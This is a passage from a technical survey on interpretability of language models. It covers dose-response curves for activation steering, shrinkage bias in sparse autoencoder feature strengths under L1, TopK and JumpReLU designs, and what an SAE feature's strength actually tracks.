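The behavior scores clustered at 1 and 5, so few answers scored near the averages. This also happened with prompting and without any intervention, so the judge or the choice of behaviors may be partly responsible. Sprejer and colleagues used one set of target values for each behavior and so didn't measure a curve across steering strengths, but they found that steering can reduce accuracy and coherence. Steering towards humor left the smaller model with 32% correct answers and a coherence score of 1.4.

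### Curves that stay flat

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered small models with emotion vectors while the models made choices in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They measured how far each decision moved, as a share of the possible range. In most models the shift grew with steering strength. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, it rose from 0.19 at a strength of 0.6 to 0.25 at a strength of 1.5. The shift hardly changed in the three Gemma 3 models, going from 0.227 to 0.228 in the 4-billion-parameter version.

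The decisions moved by almost a quarter of the range even at the lowest dose, which is evidence that the doses were not too small for Gemma. Pinto needed a dose of about 2,300 to reach half of the full effect in the larger Gemma 3 12B. If that scale applied here, a vector of length 1.5 would be negligible and the decisions should barely have moved.

A control with random vectors helps to explain this. They shifted decisions by about as much as emotion vectors did in nearly every model, including Gemma. A shift that doesn't depend on the steering strength or the direction isn't a response to emotion. But in models such as Qwen2.5 0.5B, emotion vectors tended to move decisions the way psychologists would expect in people, and random vectors didn't.

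A flat curve can also mean that researchers steered at the wrong layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied Gemma 2 2B's final scoring matrix to the activations at each layer to find where the correct answer first became readable in the form the model uses for output. At layer 15 the matrix never gave the correct answer, although a small neural network trained on the same activations recovered it more than 70% of the time for all five question types. Steering for these facts had no effect in middle layers and worked only in late ones.

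The effect of steering also depends on the concept. Across 24 pairs of categories, the best score on the output-matrix test in any layer predicted how much steering could raise the probability of the chosen answer (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model). In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards a continent raised its probability by 0.77, while steering for whether a number is odd or even typically raised the probability of the chosen answer by less than 0.01. A flat curve therefore shows that adding this vector at this layer doesn't change the output, but the model may still represent the concept there.

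### Steering a storm

Graded steering works best in a study that began as an art project. For *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026), a literary artist rated all 529 paragraphs of Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* on the Beaufort scale, from 0 for calm to 12 for a hurricane. The researchers built a vector from the difference between the calmest and stormiest paragraphs. They used it to steer Llama 3.2 3B as it wrote an endless story, aiming to match the rise and fall of the novella's storm. They scored each new passage with a probe trained on the rated paragraphs.

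With the plain method, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the target, compared with 0.36 when the prompt named the wind force. A third method generated several passages at different settings and kept the one whose probe score was closest to the target. Its correlation was 0.96, but the same probe selected and scored the passages. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and had the artist rate shuffled passages without knowing their targets. The artist's ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the target for this method and 0.29 for prompting.

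The vector came only from the two ends of the scale, yet it produced passages of intermediate storminess that a human reader could rank. This is better evidence of graded control than an average over many prompts, because the artist rated individual passages. It still isn't a dose-response curve for one direction, because the researchers searched over layers as well as strengths and selected for gradation by keeping the eight settings whose probe scores were most evenly spaced. A judge model classified 65% of passages from plain steering as degenerate, compared with 50% without steering. Many of these had drifted away from the story or become incoherent.

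### Prompts that move the wrong way

Steerability is an average over prompts, so it can hide prompts on which steering pushes the model away from the intended behavior. If the logit difference rises by 3 on 70% of prompts and falls by 1 on the other 30%, the average gain is still 1.8. Braun therefore also measured the share of prompts for which adding the vector lowered the logit difference.

This share varied across the 36 behaviors, and was smaller when the individual activation differences between the two answers pointed in similar directions and when the projections of the two groups overlapped less. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. Earlier work that Braun cites found that steering can also be unreliable because models sometimes favor particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even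 when the training data is balanced.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the variation is unavoidable because, under superposition, adding one concept's vector disturbs other concepts in ways that depend on what the prompt already contains.

Gao and colleagues define a separate axis for each prompt as the difference between its activation and the activation for the same prompt with an instruction to express the concept. A shared steering vector never matches this axis exactly, so it has one part along the axis and another at right angles to it. The part along the axis moves the output towards fluent text that expresses the concept. According to their hypothesis, the part at right angles lies mostly in a plane, and its angle in that plane determines whether it helps or hinders. They call the helpful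 angles sensitive sectors. The hypothesis is named after the cylinder, whose coordinates are an axis, a distance from it and an angle.

A steering vector for joy might also contain some informality. That informality could help a wedding speech sound joyful, but it could conflict with the rest of a law firm's letter, so that joy appeared only at a much higher steering strength.

If the hypothesis is correct, the slope of a dose-response curve would depend on both the vector and the prompt, and the published curves would be averages over prompts that respond at different strengths. Researchers could still estimate the size of the sideways part, but they couldn't predict its effect on a particular prompt from the vector and the prompt's axis. Two prompts with the same projection, steered by the same amount, could express the concept to different degrees.

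Gao and colleagues tested this on 100 concepts in two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, it took a higher strength to make the concept appear and to make the text incoherent. This fits the hypothesis, but shrinking one part of a vector shortens the whole vector, which would raise both thresholds anyway. The sideways part may also contain some of the concept, since an average over many examples can capture aspects that a single prompt's axis misses.

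For each pair of prompts, they then compared the similarity of the axes with the difference in the strength at which the concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero, so similar axes don't imply similar responses. The response could still be predictable in principle from the full activation, which contains much more information than the axis. The sensitive sectors are the most distinctive part of the hypothesis, and the evidence for them comes mostly from maps of the loss around individual prompts. These maps show stable regions where steering works and others where it fails.

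### What a smooth curve shows about unsteered activations

If the output changes steadily as researchers add more of a direction, and random vectors of the same length don't have this effect, then the direction influences the output. A probe can't establish that influence. But this doesn't show that the model uses the magnitude along the direction as a scale when nobody is steering it.

Steering often takes the projection far outside its natural range. Suppose the projection onto a fear direction lies between 1 and 6 in ordinary text, and a curve shows fear rising as the projection goes from 1 to 50. Most of that curve describes activations that never occur naturally. If the curve is nearly flat between 1 and 6, the differences between mildly and extremely frightened texts would have almost no effect on the output through this direction. Braun's coordinates make it easy to check which part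 of a curve falls in the natural range, because they place natural and steered activations on the same line, with the two group averages at −1 and 1. But Braun treats a position on that line as the strength of a behavior only if the direction matches the model's own representation and magnitude encodes strength, which the curve alone can't confirm.

A jagged curve doesn't rule out a smooth internal scale either, since such a scale could also make the birth year the model gives for Karl Popper change in steps.

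A better test would compare a natural difference in projection with a steered one of the same size. Suppose a text about a furious customer has a projection of 6 onto an anger direction, and a text about an annoyed customer has a projection of 4. Researchers could subtract 2 from the first text's projection and see whether the model continues that text as it would continue the second. If it does, the model uses the magnitude to distinguish fury from annoyance. If it still continues the text as though the customer were furious, it must get the degree of anger from somewhere else in the activations, even if its output changes smoothly with stronger steering.

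## Why sparse autoencoders underestimate feature strength

To clamp a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at a sensible value, researchers need to know how strong it is in ordinary text, but a standard SAE systematically underestimates this strength. Researchers call this bias shrinkage, and its main cause is the penalty that keeps most features inactive on any one token.

### The training loss

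An SAE's encoder converts an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and its decoder converts the strengths into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard design as

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

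ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the two vectors $b$ are learned offsets. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The training loss is the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Researchers would prefer to penalize the number of active features, but that number changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The sum of the strengths has a usable gradient and also pushes features to zero.

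During training, researchers fix the length of every feature's direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Fixing the length also means that a feature with a strength of 3 adds a vector of length 3 to the reconstruction.

### What the penalty subtracts

Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with drawing attention to shrinkage in SAEs. Wright and Sharkey's derivation uses a single feature with a true strength $g$, to which the SAE assigns a strength $a$. They divide the squared error by $d$, the number of coordinates in the activation, and write $c$ for the weight of the penalty, so the loss is

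$$\frac{(g-a)^2}{d} + c\,a.$$

Its slope with respect to $a$ is $-2(g-a)/d + c$, which is zero when

$$a = g - \frac{cd}{2}.$$

The SAE's training loss is lowest when it underestimates every strength by the same amount. If the estimated strength $a$ equals the true strength $g$, lowering $a$ slightly adds almost nothing to the squared error but reduces the penalty in proportion to the decrease.

Wright and Sharkey used $c = 0.002$ and $d = 512$, which makes the amount subtracted from each feature's strength 0.512. A feature with a true strength of 1 gets 0.49, and one with a true strength of 10 gets 9.49. The second feature is 10 times as strong as the first but appears to be about 19 times as strong. A feature with a true strength below 0.512 gets a strength of zero, as if it were absent.

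Subtracting a constant from every strength does more harm than scaling every strength down, because it removes a larger fraction of a weak feature's strength than of a strong one's. If an SAE measured every strength at 80% of its true value, the ratios between strengths would still be right, and multiplying by 1.25 would correct the readings. After subtraction, a single feature's readings above the cut-off still form an interval scale, but a doubled reading no longer means a doubled strength.

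Each feature loses a constant amount of strength only if the active features are at right angles to each other. If two features are active and the cosine between their directions is $\rho$, the same minimization reduces each strength by $cd/2$ divided by $1+\rho$. With the numbers above, each feature loses 0.34 if the cosine is 0.5 and 1.02 if it is −0.5. Cutting both strengths damages the reconstruction more when the directions overlap, so the best cuts are smaller. If the directions partly oppose each other, the errors from the two cuts partly cancel, and the cuts can be larger. A feature with the same true strength on two tokens can therefore get different readings, depending on what else is active.

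### Measurements on Pythia-70m

Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs with 2,048 features on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open model. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activations. In the last layer, they were 99.5% as long.

To repair the SAEs, they gave each feature its own scaling factor and trained the factors without the penalty. They kept the encoder frozen, because retraining it made far more features active. The factors alone reduced the squared error by 6%. Replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions raises the language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and the factors removed 16% of that increase. Retraining the features' directions as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%.

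A scaling factor can't fully undo a subtraction. Suppose a feature has a true strength of 1 on half of the tokens where it occurs and 10 on the other half, and the SAE gives 0.49 and 9.49. The factor that minimizes the squared error is about 1.06, which raises the readings to 0.52 and 10.02. The strong readings are now almost correct, but the weak ones are still only about half the true strength. Strengths that the SAE has set to zero stay at zero whatever the factor.

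The repair also made it possible to test the derivation's prediction that every feature loses the same amount, however strong or frequent it is. In layer 5, the amount the repair added to a feature was almost unrelated to the logarithm of the feature's strength (a correlation of −0.08), as predicted. But it rose with the logarithm of the feature's frequency (a correlation of 0.57), which the derivation doesn't predict. If frequent features lose more than rare ones, shrinkage can reverse which of two features appears stronger. For example, a frequent feature with a true strength of 3 that loses 1 ends up at 2, below a rare feature with a true strength of 2.5 that loses 0.3 and ends up at 2.2.

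### Regression dilution

Wright and Sharkey proposed a second cause of low strengths, which would exist even without a penalty. The cause is regression dilution, in which noise in a regression's input makes the fitted slope too small. For an SAE's encoder, the noise is interference from other features.

Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 whenever it is active, which happens on a share $p$ of tokens, and interference adds noise with a variance of 0.1 to the encoder's reading on every token. If the encoder could only multiply its reading by a constant, the constant with the smallest squared error would be

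$$\frac{25p}{25p + 0.1}.$$

For a feature active on 10% of tokens, the factor is 0.96, so a strength of 5 becomes 4.8 on average. For a feature active on 1% of tokens, the factor is 0.71, and 5 becomes 3.6. Rare features shrink more because noise makes up a larger part of the encoder's measurement of them. A real encoder also has an offset and a cut-off at zero, which remove some of the noise, so the underestimate should be smaller than in this example.

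Retraining the scaling factors doesn't reverse dilution, because the smaller constant already minimizes the error. Dilution also can't explain why the retraining raised frequent features the most, and Wright and Sharkey didn't explain that result.

### Shortening that no method can avoid

A reconstruction can be shorter than the original activation even without shrinkage, because some shortening is inevitable whenever the reconstruction points in a slightly wrong direction. Sam Marks pointed this out, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues thank him for finding an error in their first measure of shrinkage.

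Suppose the activation is (4, 3) and the SAE has only one feature, with the direction (1, 0). Its closest possible reconstruction is (4, 0), which is 80% as long as the activation. Lengthening the reconstruction to (5, 0), to match the activation's length, would increase the error. More generally, an SAE that misses 20% of the squared length of its activations, and is otherwise as accurate as possible, produces reconstructions about 89% as long as the originals, the same as the highest figure for the first five layers of Pythia-70m.

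Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore measure shrinkage by how much one would have to rescale all of an SAE's reconstructions to minimize the error. If dividing them by $\gamma$ gives the smallest error, then

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over activations. In the example, the reconstruction (4, 0) gives $\gamma = 16/16 = 1$, so there is no shrinkage. The reconstruction (3.2, 0) gives $10.24/12.8 = 0.8$.

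The paper's first version had the wrong formula for $\gamma$. If an SAE reconstructs a strength of 1 as 0.5, $\gamma$ should be 0.5, but the first formula gave 0.58. The original and corrected formulas agree when there is no shrinkage, and the correction didn't change the paper's conclusions. Standard SAEs had a $\gamma$ below 1, and it fell further as $\lambda$ increased.

The repair on Pythia-70m helps to separate avoidable from inevitable shortening, because Wright and Sharkey trained the new factors and directions without a penalty. In the first five layers, the reconstructions grew to 92% to 98% of the original length. This removed 45% to 80% of the shortfall, depending on the layer, so roughly that much was avoidable. The rest may come from inevitable shortening, dilution, or features that the SAE had wrongly set to zero.

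### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders

In a standard SAE, the encoder's output determines both which features are active and how strong they are, but only the first needs a penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues built the gated SAE to separate the two. A gate determines whether a feature is on, and a second path computes its strength. Both use the same encoder weights, but each has its own offset, and the second path also has its own scale. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate.

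Suppose the shared weights give 3 for a feature on some token. The gate might subtract 2 and get 1, which is positive, so the feature is on. The penalty applies to that 1. The second path can still output 3, because a smaller output would not reduce the penalty.

Gated SAEs had a $\gamma$ of about 1 and needed about half as many active features as standard SAEs for comparable reconstruction. To measure how much of this improvement came from removing shrinkage, the researchers froze a standard SAE trained on a one-layer language model and learned a new scale and offset for each feature's strength. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the improvement. The L1 penalty apparently also makes the SAE learn worse directions, which correcting the strengths afterwards doesn't change.

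In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the L1 penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each token and sets the others to zero. The training loss is the reconstruction error alone, so nothing pushes the remaining strengths down.

The cut-off in a TopK SAE varies from token to token, however. If $k$ is 2 and the encoder's outputs on a token are 5, 4 and 3, the feature with 3 gets a strength of zero. On a token where the outputs are 3, 1 and 0.5, the same feature keeps its strength of 3. A strength of zero can therefore mean that a feature is absent or that two others are stronger.

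*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each feature its own threshold. Outputs below the threshold become zero, and those above it are unchanged. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active features, so each active feature adds $\lambda$ whether its strength is 1 or 100.

They also describe another way that ReLU lowers strengths. Suppose the encoder's output for a feature is between 5 and 9 on tokens that have it and goes up to 2 on tokens that don't. To remove the false positives, a ReLU encoder has to lower its offset by 2, which also reduces the true strengths to between 3 and 7. An encoder with a threshold of 2 instead sets outputs of 2 or less to zero and leaves higher outputs unchanged.

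With a single feature, it is worth keeping the feature under a count penalty if leaving it out would add more to the squared error than $\lambda$. A feature with a true strength $g$ therefore survives if $g^2 > \lambda$, and its strength is then exactly $g$. If $\lambda$ is 0.262, the cut-off is 0.512, the same as in the example for the L1 penalty:

| True strength | With an L1 penalty | With a count penalty |
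|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.49 | 10 |

Both penalties eliminate weak features, but only the L1 penalty distorts the others.

JumpReLU SAEs are trained with a penalty on the number of active features. This number has no useful gradient, so training estimates one from the tokens on which a feature's output is close to its threshold. The penalty adjusts only the thresholds, and the rest of the SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations. On Gemma 2 9B, with the same number of active features, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than gated SAEs and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs.

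### Re-fitting the strengths

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage more directly. They ran an SAE's encoder and recorded which features were active on each token. Keeping that set and the features' directions fixed, they searched for the non-negative strengths that minimized the reconstruction error. Most strengths should rise if the SAE underestimates them, while about as many should rise as fall if its errors are unbiased.

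Re-fitting raised the strengths on average in standard SAEs but caused no average change in TopK SAEs, where the individual changes were also smaller. It closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two types. This result, like the one from the frozen SAE with new scales and offsets, suggests that TopK SAEs also have better directions or choose better sets of active features.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a network of the kind in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network compressed 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and learned to represent the 22 most important. Bal trained a standard SAE and a TopK SAE on its activations, both with about 4 active features per input, and re-fitted the strengths on 5,000 new inputs:

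| | Fall in squared error | Average change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE (L1) | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK SAE | 64.8% | −0.05% |

In the standard SAE, the original strengths were on average about 82% of the re-fitted ones. Bal concludes that this bias matters whenever researchers rank features by strength, compare strengths between inputs or raise an alarm when a strength passes a fixed threshold. The size of the bias will differ in real language models, since it depends on $\lambda$ and the features' strength.

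The TopK result also shows that strengths can be unbiased without being accurate. Re-fitting removed almost two thirds of the TopK SAE's error but hardly changed the average strength, so many individual strengths must have been too high and others too low. An ordinary encoder can't avoid all error of this kind. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that one linear step followed by a nonlinear function can't recover the correct strengths for every input when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together. Methods that solve for the strengths of each activation separately, as the re-fitting test does, can get closer but take more computation.

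The re-fitting test keeps the set of active features fixed, so it can't detect a feature that the SAE has wrongly set to zero. Bal found such cases even in a TopK SAE that had learned a matching direction for all 22 features. The SAE never gave two of these features a positive strength when they were present alone, although the absolute cosine between each feature's true direction and the learned one was above 0.999. The network had stored each of them in the opposite direction to another feature. The SAE had learned only one direction for each pair, and its encoder discards negative values, so it underestimated the strengths of these two features by 100% for a reason unrelated to the penalty.

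### Practice in 2026

By 2026, most of the best-performing SAEs no longer used the L1 penalty. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK as nearly equivalent at the state of the art. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit across a batch of tokens, so a complex token can have more active features than a simple one.

Google's Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection, provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, its penalty grows with the squared difference between the number of active features and a target $L_0^\star$:

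$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2.$$

Here $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of active features. A second penalty applies to features that are active too often. Neither penalty depends on how strongly a feature activates.

Strengths from different unbiased SAEs can still have different units. Gao and colleagues rescale each activation to length 1 before encoding it, so their strengths are relative to the length of the token's activation. McDougall and colleagues divide all activations by one fixed number during training and convert the result back afterwards, so their strengths are in the activations' original units. Two tokens can have the same projection onto a feature's direction even though one's activation is three times as long as the other's. Ignoring offsets, the first method would give the shorter activation three times the strength of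 the longer one, and the second would give both the same strength.

The L1 penalty is still used. *Mind the Tail* (2026) trains standard SAEs with an L1 penalty alone, alongside TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, on an image model. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses p-annealing, which replaces each strength in the penalty's sum with that strength raised to a power $p$ that falls from 1 towards 0 during training. When $p$ is 0.5, raising a strength from 10 to 11 adds only 0.15 to the sum, compared with 1 under the L1 penalty. The penalty therefore shrinks strong features only a little and comes closer to counting the active features.

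Hard cut-offs can leave many features permanently inactive, which is one reason to keep a smooth penalty. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data with strongly overlapping directions. TopK SAEs lost over 95% of their features at typical settings, while the paper's own design lost about 41%. That design gives each feature its own L1 weight, which becomes small for regularly active features, and adds a penalty on the squared strengths.

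Chaudhry and colleagues describe the varying weights as eliminating shrinkage, but the squared penalty causes some of its own. For a single feature with L1 weight $w$, their loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(g-a)^2 + \lambda_1 w\,a + \lambda_2 a^2,$$

and the strength that minimizes it is

$$a = \frac{g-\lambda_1 w}{1+2\lambda_2}.$$

As $w$ approaches zero, the subtraction disappears but the division remains. If $\lambda_2$ were 0.05, every strength would be about 9% too low. This scaling error preserves the ratios between feature strengths, at least when the features are at right angles to each other.

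*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deliberately restored a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs, which made their features more similar between training runs. It reports that without the penalty, SAEs trained from different random starting points can represent the main direction of variation in different ways. Suppose an activation has a component of length 10 along this direction. An SAE can represent it with one feature that points the same way and has a strength of 10, or with two features at 60° on either side, each with a strength of 10, because their sideways parts cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect, so TopK training favors neither. An L1 penalty favors the single feature because its strength is 10, while the strengths of the pair add up to 20.

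A penalty on magnitude makes feature strengths more reproducible but biases them. Without one, a feature's strength can depend on which of several equally good decompositions the SAE happened to learn. The number of active features that researchers choose also matters. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that the wrong number leads an SAE to learn incorrect features.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The Matryoshka SAE, which trains progressively larger groups of features to each reconstruct the activation, learned the most accurate features but reconstructed the activations poorly. Another type of SAE improved its reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features.

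Their benchmark could also test strengths, because it assigns a known strength to every active feature. But its metrics measure only reconstruction quality, direction accuracy, and whether each feature is active on the right inputs. An SAE could therefore score well on the feature metrics and still have biased strengths. Even an unbiased strength might track something other than a concept's intensity.

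## What a sparse autoencoder feature's strength tracks

Suppose an SAE estimates feature strengths without bias, and its Golden Gate Bridge feature has a strength of 10 on one text and 2 on another. The first text might have more to do with the bridge, its wording might make the topic clearer, or it might be closer to the feature's typical context. If strength tracks closeness to that context, a guidebook entry on the bridge could get 10 and an entry on Alcatraz, the former prison island nearby, could get 2, even though the Alcatraz entry is clearly not about the bridge.

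Most of the evidence comes from checking, at each level of strength, how often the concept is really there.

### Weak activations

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model. One feature responded to Arabic script, which a program can recognize from the characters alone. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active. Among those active tokens, the share in Arabic script rose with the feature's strength, from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at strengths above 5.

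A character either belongs to the Arabic script or doesn't, so the Arabic feature's strength can't measure intensity. It behaves like confidence, since the log-odds of Arabic rise from −1.1 to 3.9 as the feature activates more strongly. But the same rise would occur if the differences in strength among Arabic tokens were pure noise, as long as activations on non-Arabic tokens tended to be weak.

In a one-layer model, a feature also changes the score of each possible next token in proportion to its strength, apart from the effect of normalization. If one unit of strength adds 0.8 to the score of an Arabic character, a strength of 2.5 multiplies the character's odds against an unaffected token by about 7, and a strength of 5 multiplies them by about 55. A feature can shift the prediction towards something the text doesn't yet contain. For example, a feature for DNA sequences was active on the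 characters "5'-", which aren't DNA but often come just before it, and switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

Most concepts are harder to identify in text than a writing system is. In its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus grade how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features matched the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations matched the descriptions, and the match got worse as strength fell. At low strengths, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

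The researchers considered confidence, typicality, interference from other features, and flaws in the SAE as explanations. Confidence could explain the response to landmarks if the feature tracks how likely the bridge is to come up next, since a mention of Alcatraz makes that more likely. It explains less well why a transit infrastructure feature responded weakly to assembly instructions about which through-holes to use. Those instructions resemble descriptions of tunnels but give little reason to expect a train.

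Some weak activations reflect neither confidence that a concept is present nor resemblance to it. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature in a small language model that was active inside the documentation of Python code across the top 70% of its range of strengths. Below that, it was active in a wide variety of texts unrelated to code.

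Weak activations are also the most common, so how interpretable a feature looks depends on which examples are chosen. To see how interpretability varies with strength, Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's range into 11 equally wide intervals and had an annotator score examples from each. If strengths were exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 and a maximum of 11, the lowest interval would contain 63% of all activations but get the same attention as the others. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, points out that by that study's own grades, the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature was irrelevant to the bridge.

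A reader replied that activations should count in proportion to their strength, because removing weak ones harms the model's predictions less. If a feature has a strength of 1 on 60 irrelevant tokens and 9 on 40 relevant ones, only 40% of its activations are relevant, but they make up 86% of its total strength. The 86% figure is a better guide to the feature's effect on the model, but the 40% figure matters more to someone who uses the feature to flag tokens and has to check every activation.

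### Silence on relevant texts

A feature's specificity is the share of its activations on which the concept is present. In a July 2024 update, Anthropic measured sensitivity, the probability that the feature is active when the concept is present. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for their relevance to each concept, based on how often a snippet mentioned the concept and how central the concept was. They checked whether the feature was active anywhere in the snippets with high ratings. They tested features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, but the Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to include.

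The three features were inactive on most of the relevant snippets. A passage about molecules that stop nerve fibers from growing through scar tissue got a relevance rating of 10 for brain science, but the brain science feature had a strength of zero on every token. The tourist attraction feature was also inactive on a passage about the temple of Angkor Wat.

If strength measured how relevant a text is to a concept, the nerve fiber passage should have had one of the highest values. A reading of zero therefore doesn't show that a text is unrelated to brain science. Anthropic found that other features were often active where the brain science feature was not, such as one that was active near the word "brain". Similarly, the Arabic feature was inactive on some instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different Arabic feature was active.

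Several features can share one concept, each covering some of the contexts where the concept appears. A feature's strength might still track the degree of the concept within its own contexts, but comparing two texts by one feature's strength is risky if they belong to different contexts.

### Replacing strengths with on and off

If a feature's strength encoded only whether the feature is present, replacing it with 0 or 1 would lose nothing. Quirke and colleagues tested this by training SAEs and transcoders whose strengths could only be 0 or 1. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Their transcoders could learn a separate length for each feature's direction, so each feature added a fixed vector whenever it was on.

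The on/off versions explained less of the variation in activations than the ordinary versions did. Inserting them into the language model also raised its loss more, so the differences in strength contain information that the model uses. The experiment doesn't identify that information. It could be the degree of a concept, or it could be corrections for overlapping directions or for the length of the activation vector.

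Some of the information lost by making features on/off reappeared in other features. In a 135-million-parameter model, the on/off transcoder had features that were active on more than half of all tokens and were hard to interpret, while no feature of the ordinary transcoder was active on more than 10%. On/off features were easier to describe on average, but this advantage disappeared when features were weighted by how often they were active. In a single run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on/off features were easier to describe by both measures. Quirke and colleagues nevertheless advise against on/off features for most purposes, and suggest that future dictionaries mix them with continuous ones.

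On/off features can together encode an amount. For example, four features that point the same way, with lengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, can add up to any whole number from 0 to 15. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant difference in reconstruction loss between its on/off design and ordinary SAEs, but this doesn't show that amounts are unimportant, because the combination of active features may encode them instead.

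Whether on/off values are good enough also depends on the task. Quirke and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize concepts from a few transcoder features. After some extra training of the transcoders, the on/off versions beat the ordinary ones at three of the four layers tested. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) compares the two in sparse layers generally, outside language models. For TopK layers, switching to on/off values did not hurt classification, but it lowered the $R^2$ in regression by 0.010 to 0.037. This loss is small but consistent, and one would expect magnitude to matter in regression.

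Rounding activation strengths is a milder version of the same test. Quirke and colleagues mention earlier work that rounded them to 8 bits, or 256 levels, to save storage. In its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found that setting weak activations to zero could make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error, so differences among strong activations probably matter more than the difference between weak and absent ones.

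### A coordinate that measures depth

Researchers have traced how a network computes and uses a magnitude for one concept. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero, leaving few enough connections to follow by hand. One task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it was inside another list.

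An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and writes the average to one coordinate of the residual stream. The coordinate's magnitude encodes how deeply the current list is nested. A head in a later layer activates only when this value is above a threshold, and it then makes a double bracket more likely. Recording only whether the coordinate is zero or nonzero would not distinguish flat lists from nested ones.

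Because of the averaging, the value also depends on the length of the text. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two of them in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1. In 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket in 20 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also failed on them. The magnitude measures an amount, the density of opening brackets, which matches the depth only when texts have similar lengths.

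### How the dictionary changes a strength

A feature's strength also depends on which other features the SAE has learned. Suppose a quarter of all texts are about soup, and a fifth of the soup texts are about gazpacho. The soup concept has the direction (1, 0), gazpacho has (0, 1), and each has a strength of 1 when present. A text about minestrone then has the activation (1, 0), and one about gazpacho has (1, 1).

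If the SAE has room for only one feature, one might expect it to learn (1, 0) and ignore gazpacho. But it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing in some gazpacho. Ignoring offsets, the best direction $(a, b)$ of length 1 is the one that maximizes the average squared projection,

$$0.20\,a^2 + 0.05\,(a+b)^2,$$

which gives about (0.97, 0.23). The feature then has a strength of 0.97 on minestrone and 1.20 on gazpacho, although both texts contain exactly the same amount of soup.

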